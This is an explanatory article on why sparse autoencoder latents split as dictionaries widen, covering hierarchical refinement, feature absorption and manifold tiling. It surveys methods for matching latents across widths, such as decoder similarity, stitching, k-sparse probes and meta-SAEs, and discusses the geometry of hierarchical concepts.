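# Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders: telling sub-concepts, absorption and manifold tiling apart

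## Sparse autoencoders and how their latents split

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. Each part is a *latent*, a unit that fires on some inputs and stays at zero on all others. The researcher chooses the number of latents, called the dictionary width, before training, and this choice affects which latents the autoencoder learns. In a dictionary of a few thousand latents, one may fire on anything mathematical. In a dictionary ten times as wide, several narrower latents may together cover the same texts, with no single latent for mathematics. Researchers call this *feature splitting*. It has at least three possible causes, which look similar but have quite different consequences for anyone who wants to interpret latents as the model's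 concepts.

### From activation vectors to latents

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces an activation vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. The individual numbers rarely mean much on their own. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron (one coordinate of such a vector) that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

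The meaningful units may be directions rather than coordinates. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space, and the further an activation vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) pairs this with the superposition hypothesis, that a model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions because a high-dimensional space has room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles to one another.

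In Anthropic's informal research bulletin *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah conceded that he and his colleagues had conflated two claims under the word "linear". The first is that every concept takes up a single dimension. The second is that concepts add up when they occur together, and that a concept's vector grows longer in the same direction when the concept is more strongly present. Olah thinks the second claim is more fundamental. It can hold without the first, because a concept might need several dimensions and still combine with others by addition. The standard sparse autoencoder is nevertheless built on the first claim, since it gives each latent exactly one direction.

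It works in two steps. For an activation vector $x$, the encoder computes how strongly each latent $i$ fires:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is a set of weights belonging to that latent, $b_i$ is an offset, and ReLU turns negative values into zero, so the latent stays silent unless $x$ points far enough along $w_i$. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum:

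$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, the arrow that it adds to the reconstruction when it fires, and $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a constant vector. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small on average:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The L1 penalty, the sum of the activations, favors reconstructions with a smaller total activation, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the squared error. Bricken and colleagues fix every $d_i$ at length one. Without such a constraint, shrinking all the activations and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

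Researchers want a low L0, the average number of latents that fire on one input. But L0 is based on a count, which changes in whole steps and provides no useful gradient for training, so they often use L1 instead. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model at the time. In all three, an average of fewer than 300 latents fired per token.

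Nothing in this loss refers to concepts. A *feature* is a variable that the model itself represents, whereas a latent is a unit that training produces, and whether latents match features is an empirical question. Much of the literature, including the two papers just named, uses "feature" for both, which makes it easy to assume that they match instead of testing it. The encoder and decoder have separate weights, so a latent can fire on inputs that don't correspond to the direction it adds.

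### The first reported case

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of different widths on a small one-layer language model with 512-dimensional activation vectors. Their best-known example of splitting concerns base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a couple of symbols. At a width of 512, one latent seemed to fire on every token of base64 strings. At 4,096, three latents together covered the same tokens, with one firing mostly on letters and another mostly on digits.

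The third latent had no obvious rule. One token that activated it strongly decodes to six spaces in a row, which was the clue that it fires on base64 encoding ordinary ASCII text, the plain characters of English and computer code. Bricken and colleagues checked this by decoding the strings on which each latent fired most strongly. Only the third latent's strings contained readable text. At a width of 16,384, there were many more base64 latents.

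The tokenizer merges neighbouring digits, so a digit standing alone cannot be followed by another digit. This explains why the digit latent pushes the model's predictions away from digits. The effect is decent evidence that the narrower latent picks up a distinction the model uses, rather than just a convenient way to divide the data.

Widening a dictionary also adds latents for concepts that had none, which is different from splitting. Templeton and colleagues looked for latents devoted to particular chemical elements and found that elements mentioned often in the training text almost always had one, while rarely mentioned elements did not. The same held for cities, animals and foods, and wider dictionaries covered rarer items. A latent for an obscure element may therefore have no coarser predecessor. By contrast, one San Francisco latent in the same dictionaries split into two and then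 eleven as the width grew. Telling new latents from split ones requires a method for matching latents across widths.

To explain splitting, Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of features which an unlimited dictionary would return, and that many of these features form tight clusters because they have similar effects on the model's output. A small dictionary has too few latents to give each feature its own, so it returns coarser latents that together cover roughly the same features. On this view, a larger dictionary shows the same features in finer detail, so a small one is a fair summary of it and choosing the wrong width does no great harm.

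"Towards Monosemanticity" also contains early versions of the two rival explanations, absorption and manifold tiling. It reports over a hundred latents for the word "the" in different contexts, such as "the" in physics, and discusses whether the sparsity penalty might have produced them by favouring one latent for the pair over one for the word plus one for the subject. It suggests that the model does, to some extent, represent the pairs, because this allows sharper predictions. The paper also discusses continuous families of features, or "feature manifolds", some of which would have no unique description as a finite list of directions, and adds: "Perhaps this accounts for the continued feature splitting observed above."

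The idea had already appeared five months before the paper, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023). There, Olah and Joshua Batson discussed vision models that cover the orientations of a curve, which form a continuous circle, with about ten neurons that each respond to a limited range of angles. Another note in the same bulletin raised the concern that choosing too many latents would split one true feature into many parts.

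### Three explanations

Suppose a "mathematics" latent is replaced in a wider dictionary by one latent for algebra and one for geometry. The most natural reading is that the model represents algebra and geometry separately, and the wider dictionary has enough latents to capture each one. This is *hierarchical refinement*. The hierarchy is between features. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call one feature the parent and another the child if the parent is present whenever the child is. Mathematics is the parent of algebra because every text about algebra is also about mathematics, though not the reverse. Under refinement, each narrower latent, or child latent, tracks its own sub-concept.

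*Feature absorption* needs the same kind of hierarchy, but it leaves gaps in where the general latent fires. A latent that seems to mean "starts with S" may fire on nearly every word with that initial but not on "short". Chanin and colleagues, who discovered and named the effect, found that a latent specific to "short" fires instead. Its decoder direction includes a share of the "starts with S" direction, so it represents both the word and its first letter. The sparsity penalty favours this because only one latent has to fire. Bricken and colleagues had already found a similar gap. Their main latent for Arabic script did not fire on the prefix "al-", and another Arabic latent fired exactly there. The firing pattern alone isn't enough to tell whether this was absorption or a harmless division of the script between two latents.

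For the last explanation, suppose a latent for temperatures is replaced by one for freezing weather, one for mild and one for hot. There may be no sub-concepts here, only a continuous scale that the dictionary has divided into bands. A *feature manifold* is a curved, low-dimensional set of activations along which the value of a concept varies continuously, and *tiling* is the covering of such a set by latents that each respond to a limited region of it. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) varied temperatures, ages, days and colours in otherwise similar sentences. The activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B formed smooth curved shapes, with similar values next to each other. When the researchers pushed activations along such a shape, the model's answers also changed smoothly. In their framework, the one-dimensional picture is the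 special case in which the manifold is a straight ray. They acknowledge that it is still unknown whether real activations satisfy the strict mathematical definition of a manifold.

The usual definition of splitting does not separate these cases. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) formally defines a broad latent as split if the inputs on which it fires are roughly the union of the inputs of several narrower latents, which hardly overlap. Latents for algebra and geometry can meet that condition. So can latents for three temperature bands that overlap little at the edges, or a latent for "short" together with one for "starts with S, except short". *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) treats absorption as ordinary splitting in which one of the narrower categories is "none of the others". The distinction between splitting and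 tiling is also unclear. Bricken and colleagues noted that several features which tend to occur together might themselves count as a manifold. Olah suggested looking for continuity. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some reason to think of one continuous variable rather than seven separate days.

### What turns on the answer

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) says it is unclear whether a split reflects structure in the model or improves the dictionary's objective without recovering any additional features. Two habits of interpretation depend on which explanation is correct.

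Whether a child latent can be read as a concept depends on the kind of split. If the split is a refinement, this reading is safe enough, and a latent that fires on algebra can be labelled "algebra". Under absorption, the labels mislead in two ways. The general feature may be present even when the general latent does not fire, and the specific latent also carries the general feature, which its label omits. Chanin and colleagues worry most about uses where a latent has to catch every instance of something, such as biased or deceptive behaviour, and a latent that misses some instances without warning is poorly suited to these. With tiling, the label "mild weather" describes the inputs correctly but misses the underlying object, which is the whole scale. Bhalla and colleagues argue that strengthening a single such latent pushes the activation off the manifold, when the aim was to move along it.

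The other habit is to treat the number of latents as the number of features. In a 2024 note for Anthropic, Olah starts from a dictionary that had resolved 13 million features. Claude has information about small coffee shops in San Francisco neighbourhoods for which no latent exists, and from this he infers that at least a hundred times as many features remain unseen. But the 13 million are latents, and they amount to 13 million features only if each latent stands for a different one.

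Absorption can change what latents represent without changing how many there are. Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder with four latents on a toy dataset with four features, one of which (the child) occurred only when another (the parent) did. The autoencoder learned one latent per feature, but the parent's latent didn't fire when the child was present, and the child's latent added both features' directions.

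Tiling can also limit how many features a dictionary finds. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) treats training as a problem of allotting latents to features. If all features are simple on-off directions, the best use of each additional latent is to represent the next most frequent feature, so a million latents find a million features. This agrees with what Templeton and colleagues saw with the chemical elements. Michaud and colleagues then made the most frequent feature a manifold on which finer tiling keeps reducing the loss slowly, however many latents already tile it. In that simulation, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because nearly all the other latents tiled the manifold. They do not claim that real dictionaries behave this way, since that depends on how common the various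 features are and on the shape of the manifolds, both of which are unknown. When they trained autoencoders on toy manifolds whose points also varied in intensity, the tiling stopped early.

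## Matching a coarse latent to its successors in a larger dictionary

Training produces latents in no particular order, so latent 300 in one dictionary has no connection with latent 300 in another. Before asking why a "mathematics" latent split, a researcher has to show that the algebra and geometry latents in the wider dictionary cover what the mathematics latent covered, rather than texts that the smaller dictionary missed.

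### Similar directions and similar firing

Comparing decoder directions takes the least compute. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For each latent in the larger dictionary, the researcher finds the latent in the smaller one with the highest cosine similarity and treats it as the candidate parent. The search has to start from the larger dictionary, because starting from the smaller one and taking each latent's single nearest neighbour in the larger would return only one successor per latent, so no split would show up.

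In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents for GPT-2 Small. Some latents are nearly the same in both, and one pair has a cosine similarity of 0.99. Others, such as the larger dictionary's latent for the phrase "make sure", have no counterpart. Bussmann and Leask list that latent's nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary in an earlier post about the same work, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*. The closest, at 0.35, fires on words like "suggest" and "note". The next two, at about 0.30, concern certainty ("surely", "no doubt") and protection.

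The alternative is to compare when latents fire. Bricken and colleagues did this with a cosine similarity between activations, which in its plain form is:

$$\rho(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_j f_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]\;\mathbb{E}[f_k^2]}}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. The score is 1 if two latents always fire together in a fixed proportion, and 0 if they never fire together. Leask and colleagues preferred decoder directions because comparing them takes less compute and because they determine what a latent adds to the reconstruction. The choice made little difference in their two smallest dictionaries, where one measure accounted for 87% of the variance in the other among pairs with a decoder similarity above 0.5.

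This agreement was observed in those dictionaries and isn't guaranteed in others. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) that the two measures can disagree completely, even when both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly. Two latents can add the same direction but never fire on the same input, or always fire together but add directions at right angles.

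They also show that firing similarity understates the match when a latent splits many ways. In their idealised split, the parent fires with strength $z$, and each child fires with the same strength on its own share of the parent's inputs and is silent elsewhere. All of them have the same decoder direction. Let $m$ be the parent's average squared activation, which they call its energy, and $m_i$ the part of it that falls on child $i$'s inputs. The numerator of the formula is then $m_i$ and the denominator is $\sqrt{m\,m_i}$, so

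$$\rho(\text{parent}, \text{child } i) = \sqrt{m_i/m}$$

When a parent latent splits into two equal children, each child has a similarity of 0.71 to the parent. The similarity is 0.50 with four children and would be 0.30 with eleven, the number of San Francisco latents in the widest of Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries. A cut-off of 0.7 would accept the two-way split and reject the other two, even though every child in them is an exact part of the parent. The fraction of a child's inputs on which the parent also fires avoids this problem, since it is 100% in all three cases.

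Suvorikova and colleagues avoid the problem by matching whole dictionaries at once. They give each latent a weight equal to its share of the dictionary's total energy, then move all the weight from one dictionary to the other with the smallest total penalty, where moves between less similar latents are penalized more. This is an optimal transport problem, and its solution can divide one latent's weight among several counterparts. If the split occurred in isolation, each child would receive exactly its share $m_i/m$. In a full dictionary, the weight has to be allocated across all the latents together, so the shares may differ from these values.

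### Do the children add up to the parent?

A list of similar latents can still leave much of the parent unaccounted for. The definition of splitting from *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, already given in words, addresses this. With $\theta$ for the broad latent's inputs and $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_r$ for those of the narrower ones, it requires roughly that

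$$\theta \approx \bigcup_{j=1}^{r} \theta_j \qquad \text{and} \qquad \theta_j \cap \theta_l \approx \varnothing \ \text{ for } j \neq l$$

Suppose a mathematics latent fires on 1,000 tokens in a sample. In the wider dictionary, an algebra latent fires on 550 tokens and a geometry latent on 430, with 30 in common, so together they cover 950. If 900 of those are among the original 1,000, the children cover 90% of the parent's tokens, fire on 50 others, and overlap on about 3% of their union. This is fairly convincing evidence of a split. If they covered only 400 of the 1,000, either the list of children would be incomplete or the wider dictionary would have divided the material some other way.

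The sparsity penalty should keep overlap low. An exact fit is still unlikely, because nothing in training forces a larger dictionary to match the boundaries of a smaller one. The definition doesn't set a tolerance for "roughly", so researchers have to choose one. It also covers only where latents fire, not what they add to the reconstruction.

### Stitching

Leask and colleagues' main method, stitching, tests what a latent adds. Because a reconstruction is a sum over latents, one can take latent $k$ from the larger dictionary, with its own encoder weights and decoder direction, and insert it into the smaller one:

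$$\hat{x}_{\text{stitched}} = \hat{x}_{\text{small}} + f_k(x)\, d_k$$

(They also mix the constant vectors of the two dictionaries, but these are almost identical, so this hardly matters.) If the mean squared error falls, the latent has supplied information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and it counts as *novel*. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had the information and the stitched one now adds it twice. For example, if the existing latents already add the right amount along some direction and the inserted latent adds that amount again, the total is twice what it should be. Leask and colleagues call such a latent a *reconstruction latent*. It can enter the smaller dictionary only by replacing the latents that already supply the same information.

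Finding the right replacements by trial would mean testing an enormous number of combinations, so Leask and colleagues first sort the larger dictionary's latents by decoder similarity. A latent whose highest cosine similarity to the smaller dictionary is below a threshold goes into the novel group, and the rest go into the reconstruction group. They then link every pair of latents, one from each dictionary, whose similarity exceeds the threshold. Each connected group forms a family, and a swap replaces the family's latents from the smaller dictionary with those from the larger one. An ordinary split appears as a family with one latent from the smaller dictionary and several from the larger one.

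They applied this to eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. The residual stream is the running activation vector to which each layer adds its output. To check a second model, they used two dictionaries, of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for its Gemma 2 models. They set the threshold at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma, based on where inserted latents tended to switch from lowering the error to raising it. This large difference suggests that the threshold has to be calibrated for each pair of dictionaries.

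Bussmann and Leask inserted each of the 1,536 latents separately into the 768-latent dictionary and counted the effects:

| Group, by highest decoder similarity | Error falls | Error rises |
|---|---|---|
| Novel (0.7 or below) | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction (above 0.7) | 281 | 598 |

The threshold identifies novel latents very well. Inserting all 657 of them together reduced the smaller dictionary's error by almost 10%. "Make sure" is one of the 657, and the smaller dictionary's error is considerably higher on inputs where that latent fires. But almost a third of the latents classified as reconstruction latents also lowered the error, perhaps because a latent can point mostly along an old direction and still add something new. An algebra latent that shares a general mathematical component with its parent would probably do this. A split child may therefore fall in either row's "error falls"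 column, and the two groups are better understood as the ends of a scale.

Swapping a whole family almost always lowers L0, because the larger dictionary needs fewer active latents to convey similar information. Its effect on the error is less clear. Leask and colleagues write that swaps reduce the error on average when moving step by step from a dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288, but in an appendix caption they write that swaps generally increase it. The two statements may refer to different starting points, because in the stepwise experiment they inserted the novel latents before making any swaps.

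The families also show that a latent need not have a single parent. Some latents in the larger dictionary closely resemble several in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this with a hypothetical model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary may have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, while a larger one may have nine, one for each combination, because "blue square" then requires one active latent instead of two. Calling this a split of "blue" is only half right, since "square" has split as well. (The same group built meta-SAEs, autoencoders that break decoder directions into simpler parts, to examine such combinations.)

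### Splits within one dictionary

Chanin and colleagues measure splitting without a second dictionary. They take a labelled concept, such as "this token starts with L", and test how many latents are needed to recognise it. They use a *k-sparse probe*, a simple classifier restricted to $k$ latents. To choose these, they train a classifier on all the latents with an L1 penalty on its weights, then keep the $k$ with the largest weights. They then train a second classifier on those $k$ alone to get the score.

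The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of tokens selected by the classifier that start with L) and recall (the share of tokens starting with L that it selects), and is low if either is low. Chanin and colleagues increase $k$ one step at a time, up to 15, and count a split whenever an additional latent raises F1 by more than 0.03. They chose 0.03 after inspecting individual cases, in which real splits raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1.

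Chanin and colleagues give an example from a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 latents, for layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B. Latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l", and latent 7657 on tokens that start with an uppercase "L". Each alone misses the other's tokens, so F1 jumps when the probe goes from one latent to two. For the letter N, F1 stays roughly flat as the probe uses more latents. They don't regard the L split as a problem, because both latents are easy to find and label, and separating upper and lower case is useful for some purposes. Across the 16,000- and 65,000-latent dictionaries they tested, splits were more common where fewer latents fired per input.

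This is a slightly different use of "split", because the coarse object is a human label, and there may be no smaller dictionary in which a single latent fires on every token that starts with L. The measure shows that a concept is spread over several latents, but not that widening the dictionary caused this. It also depends on labels, which are easy to get for first letters and much harder to get for a latent that nobody has interpreted yet. An unexpected split, like the base64 latent that fires on encoded ASCII text, would go unnoticed unless someone had already thought of base64. Where labels exist, the probe is also the starting point for Chanin and colleagues' absorption rate.

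### False matches

Two near-identical latents in the larger dictionary look like a two-way split because both have high decoder similarity to the same latent in the smaller one. Their firing sets distinguish them from children, since duplicates overlap almost completely and children should hardly overlap. The k-sparse probe also skips exact duplicates, because a second copy adds no information.

Dead latents, which never fire, cause a different mistake. A latent that died partway through training may keep the decoder direction it had learned, and a comparison of directions alone would then accept it as a child. Its contribution is always zero, so stitching it in would not change the reconstruction error, and Suvorikova and colleagues' energy weights would give it zero weight. The simplest remedy is to remove dead latents before matching, identifying them on a sample large enough that rare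 latents don't look dead. Leask and colleagues don't report how many of their families contain duplicates or dead latents.

The random seed, which fixes the initial weights, is a more serious difficulty because it affects so many latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on a layer of the small language model Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. They paired the latents one to one to maximise the average similarity, and counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder weights both gave that match with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared, and only 30% in a comparison with 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B. Many of the differences between a small dictionary and a wide one might therefore have appeared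 without any change in width.

How much the seed matters depends on the kind of dictionary. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size, 94% of the latents passed the 0.7 threshold, against 57% between widths 768 and 1,536, so the seed is unlikely to explain most of their 657 novel latents. But those dictionaries are relatively small and use the L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose's main experiments used TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest activations on each input, and they too found more overlap between seeds with L1. They also found that overlap falls as dictionaries get wider, so the seed matters more in the wide dictionaries where most splitting happens.

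They also warn that agreement between two Gemma Scope dictionaries may be weaker evidence than it seems. DeepMind's interpretability team told them that every dictionary in the collection started from the same seed. It is unclear whether a common seed has much effect when the widths differ.

The obvious control is to train several dictionaries at each width from different seeds and see whether the split recurs. But requiring the same individual children every time may be too strict. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that latents which vary between seeds are often concentrated in low-dimensional subspaces which do not vary. The latents from different runs cover the same region of activation space but divide it along different axes. Researchers should then compare the spaces that the children span, because the parent has successors in each run even if no child from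 one run matches a child from another.

The coarse latent may also be a mixture of features rather than a more general concept that includes them. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a dictionary with too few latents can lower its error by merging features that tend to occur together into one latent, which is called hedging. If two such features get their own latents in a wider dictionary, the matching methods will still report a split.

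A split that recurs across seeds and passes every check on firing and reconstruction error may still have any of the three causes. A child's decoder direction can resemble the parent's because the child is a special case of the same concept, because it has absorbed part of the parent's direction, or because it covers a stretch of the same curve. The discussion under Bussmann and Leask's post includes an example in which the split itself is hardly in doubt. A single weekday latent in the 768-latent GPT-2 dictionary splits into latents for the individual days at a width of 49,152, and its direction is close to the average of theirs. One would expect this if the model represented seven separate concepts with something in common, but also if the days lay on a circle and the wider dictionary had a latent at each of seven points.

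## When the narrower latents are genuine sub-concepts

Hierarchical refinement involves two claims. One is that the model represents the sub-concepts separately. The other is about how training distributes latents, and it is easier to write down.

### How a wider dictionary spends its latents

Michaud and colleagues begin with a simple case before they turn to manifolds. Each feature $i$ is a single direction, present with strength 1 on a fraction $p_i$ of inputs and absent from the rest. They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features lie at right angles. The total loss is then a sum with one term per feature:

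$$\sum_i p_i\,L(n_i), \qquad L(0)=1, \qquad L(n)=\lambda \ \text{ for } n\ge 1$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of latents that serve feature $i$. A feature without a latent adds its squared length, which is 1, to the loss when it is active. One latent reconstructs the feature perfectly, leaving only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$, and a second latent gives no further improvement. The first latent therefore reduces the expected loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, where $p_i$ is the feature's frequency. Since this reduction grows with frequency, $N$ latents go to the $N$ most frequent features. If frequencies follow a power law, $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the total loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, which has the same form as the scaling curves of real dictionaries.

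Taken literally, this model contains no splitting. Mathematics is more frequent than algebra, so it gets its latent first. When algebra gets one too, the mathematics latent stays, and both fire on texts about algebra. A wider dictionary would only add latents. A coarse latent can be replaced only if it first represented several features at once, which requires their directions to be close together. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that features form tight clusters, which would meet this requirement.

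Suppose two features never occur together, have length 1 and point 60° apart. A single latent halfway between them is 30° from each, so it leaves a squared error of $\sin^2 30° = 0.25$. Giving each feature its own latent removes this error without raising L0. If the pair occurs on a fraction $p$ of inputs, splitting lowers the average loss by $0.25p$, while adding a latent for a missing feature of frequency $q$ lowers it by $q(1-\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the L0 penalty coefficient. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the split comes first whenever the pair is more than 3.6 times as frequent as the missing feature. For features only 20° apart, the pair has to be about 30 times as frequent. A common coarse latent can therefore split before a rare concept has a latent.

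### Fine features or composites

In this account, the fine features are real and the small dictionary merges them. In a rival account, the model has fewer basic features, and many narrow latents are sums of these. Leask and colleagues credit the idea to several earlier works, including one by Evan Anders and colleagues on small toy models. A *composite latent* is one whose decoder direction is the sum of several features that occur together. The sparsity penalty favours such latents.

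Take a parent feature with direction $p$ and $n$ child features with directions $c_1, \dots, c_n$, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. Whenever the parent is present, so is exactly one child, and the activation vector is $x = p + c_i$. A dictionary can give each feature its own latent. Alternatively, it can use composites with the decoder directions

$$d_i = \frac{p + c_i}{\sqrt{2}}$$

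where dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ keeps the length at 1. Each composite then fires with strength $\sqrt{2}$.

| | Separate latents | Composite latents |
|---|---|---|
| Latents needed | $n+1$ | $n$ |
| Active latents per input (L0) | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of activations (L1) | 2 | 1.41 |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |

The composites are sparser by both measures, reconstruct equally well and use one fewer latent. The best dictionary therefore has no latent for the parent, although the model represents the parent on all these inputs. A researcher who searched this dictionary for a mathematics latent would find only latents for particular kinds of mathematics.

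No other perfect reconstruction has a lower L1. The length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths, so (leaving aside the decoder's constant vector) the activations must add up to at least the length of $x$, which here is 1.41. The argument also applies without a hierarchy. For any finite set of activation vectors of equal length, a wide enough dictionary could have one latent per vector and reach the minimum on all of them with an L0 of 1. So nothing in the loss stops latents from splitting further once they match the model's own features.

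Composites reconstruct inputs imperfectly when the child's strength varies while the parent's stays fixed, because no single sum fits every input. Suppose the child is equally often at strength 0.5 and 1.5. A composite along $p + c_i$ then leaves a squared error of 0.125 and lowers L1 by 0.59 on average, so it reduces the total loss only if $\lambda$ is above roughly 0.2.

Independent features raise a different problem, because the number of combinations multiplies. Leask and colleagues' coloured shapes needed six separate latents or nine composites. With ten colours and ten shapes, the numbers would be 20 and 100. An extra latent for a pair of features that the dictionary already covers saves only $0.59\lambda$ per occurrence under an L1 penalty, against $1-\lambda$ for a feature it has missed. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the pair has to be about 15 times as frequent as the missing feature to be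 worth a latent. Hierarchies are the most favourable setting for composites, since there they need fewer latents rather than more. (If the parent sometimes occurs alone, it keeps a latent of its own that is silent when a child is present, which is absorption.)

Any two of the composite directions $d_i$ share the component $p$, which puts them exactly 60° apart, like the pair of fine features in the earlier example. The activation vectors are therefore the same under both accounts, apart from their overall length, and we cannot tell from the activations on these inputs whether the model has a cluster of fine features or one parent and several children. Evidence has to come from inputs on which the parent occurs alone or the parent and child strengths vary separately, or from later layers that use the parent's direction by itself.

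Hierarchies are also less disputed than independent features. If $c_i$ stands for algebra and the model represents algebra, the composite latent tracks a real sub-concept, although its direction also includes mathematics. A "blue square" latent is more suspect, because the model may represent blue and square without using the combination.

### Breaking latents down again

To look for composites, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 Small dictionary, using each direction as a training example in place of an activation vector. Because there were so few examples, they went through the data 2,000 times. The meta-SAE had 2,304 units, which they call meta-latents, and an average of four were active for each direction. It used BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so some directions could have more than four active meta-latents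 and others fewer.

The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The meta-latents for a rugby latent included sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, and words starting with R. Those for a latent representing the Android operating system included mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

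To check that the decompositions made sense, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write explanations of latents and meta-latents. They then gave it the explanations of the meta-latents active on one latent and asked it to pick that latent's explanation from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The four wrong options described random latents, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough. For example, "science" and "famous people" are enough to choose an explanation about Einstein over one about rugby, even though they don't identify Einstein specifically.

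More persuasive evidence is that the meta-latents closely resembled the latents of an ordinary GPT-2 dictionary of similar width. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest one from an ordinary dictionary and retrained only the encoder, reconstruction was only slightly worse. The wide dictionary's directions are evidently built from components that a smaller dictionary learns independently.

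Leask and colleagues conclude that latents in larger dictionaries are often not *atomic*, meaning they can be broken into simpler parts. The evidence supports this well for decoder directions, but less well for the model's concepts. With 2,304 meta-latents for 49,152 decoder directions, the meta-SAE had to mainly capture what many latents share. It explained 55% of the variance in those directions, and the other 45% may contain much of what is specific to each latent. For example, "famous German scientist" describes both Einstein and Max Planck, so whatever separates them in GPT-2 has to lie in the finer components or in the unexplained part.

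The meta-latents may not be atomic either, since they come from the same kind of sparsity objective, at a width the researchers chose. A direction that is a sum can still belong to a real sub-concept, as $p + c_i$ does when the model represents $c_i$. The meta-SAE result therefore counts against the idea that widening a dictionary leads to indivisible units, but it doesn't show that the child latents of a particular split are artefacts. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether indivisible units exist.

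### Hierarchy as right angles

The worked example assumed that parent and child directions are at right angles. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, derive this from a requirement on the model's behaviour. They study the output layer, where each token $y$ has a vector $g(y)$ and its score as the next token is the dot product of $g(y)$ with a vector for the context. They first whiten the token vectors by shifting their average to zero and rescaling them so that they spread equally in all directions.

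They count a vector $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ as representing "animal" only if adding it to the context makes animal words more likely and leaves everything else alone, including the odds between kinds of animal. Adding it raises the score of each token $y$ by $\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot g(y)$. For the odds between "dog" and "eagle" to stay the same, both scores must rise equally. All animal words must therefore have the same dot product with $\ell_{\text{animal}}$, and with a suitable origin all other words have a dot product of zero. This also gives the vector a definite length, so that subtracting one concept's vector from another's makes sense. Park and colleagues then prove, among other relations, that

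$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \perp (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ell_{\text{animal}} \perp (\ell_{\text{bird}} - \ell_{\text{mammal}})$$

The vector for "mammal" is thus the vector for "animal" plus an increment at right angles to it, like $p + c_i$ in the worked example. A child latent whose direction includes the parent points where this theory places the child concept, so the overlap is not a sign that anything went wrong.

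Park and colleagues took their test categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by "is a" relations. They used the 593 noun and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, and estimated each category's vector from some of its words. The theory predicts a score of 1 for a category's members and 0 for other words. For the noun categories, held-out members scored near 1 and random words near 0. Results for Llama 3 8B were largely similar.

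A LessWrong post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, objects that such right angles turn up almost everywhere. The same code produced similar plots for emotion words, categories filled with random objects, and random, untrained token vectors. Even joy and sadness looked orthogonal, though one would expect opposites to point in roughly opposite directions. The post argues that whitening pushes token vectors apart, and that random vectors in 2,048 dimensions, the size of Gemma-2B's, are nearly orthogonal anyway, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02.

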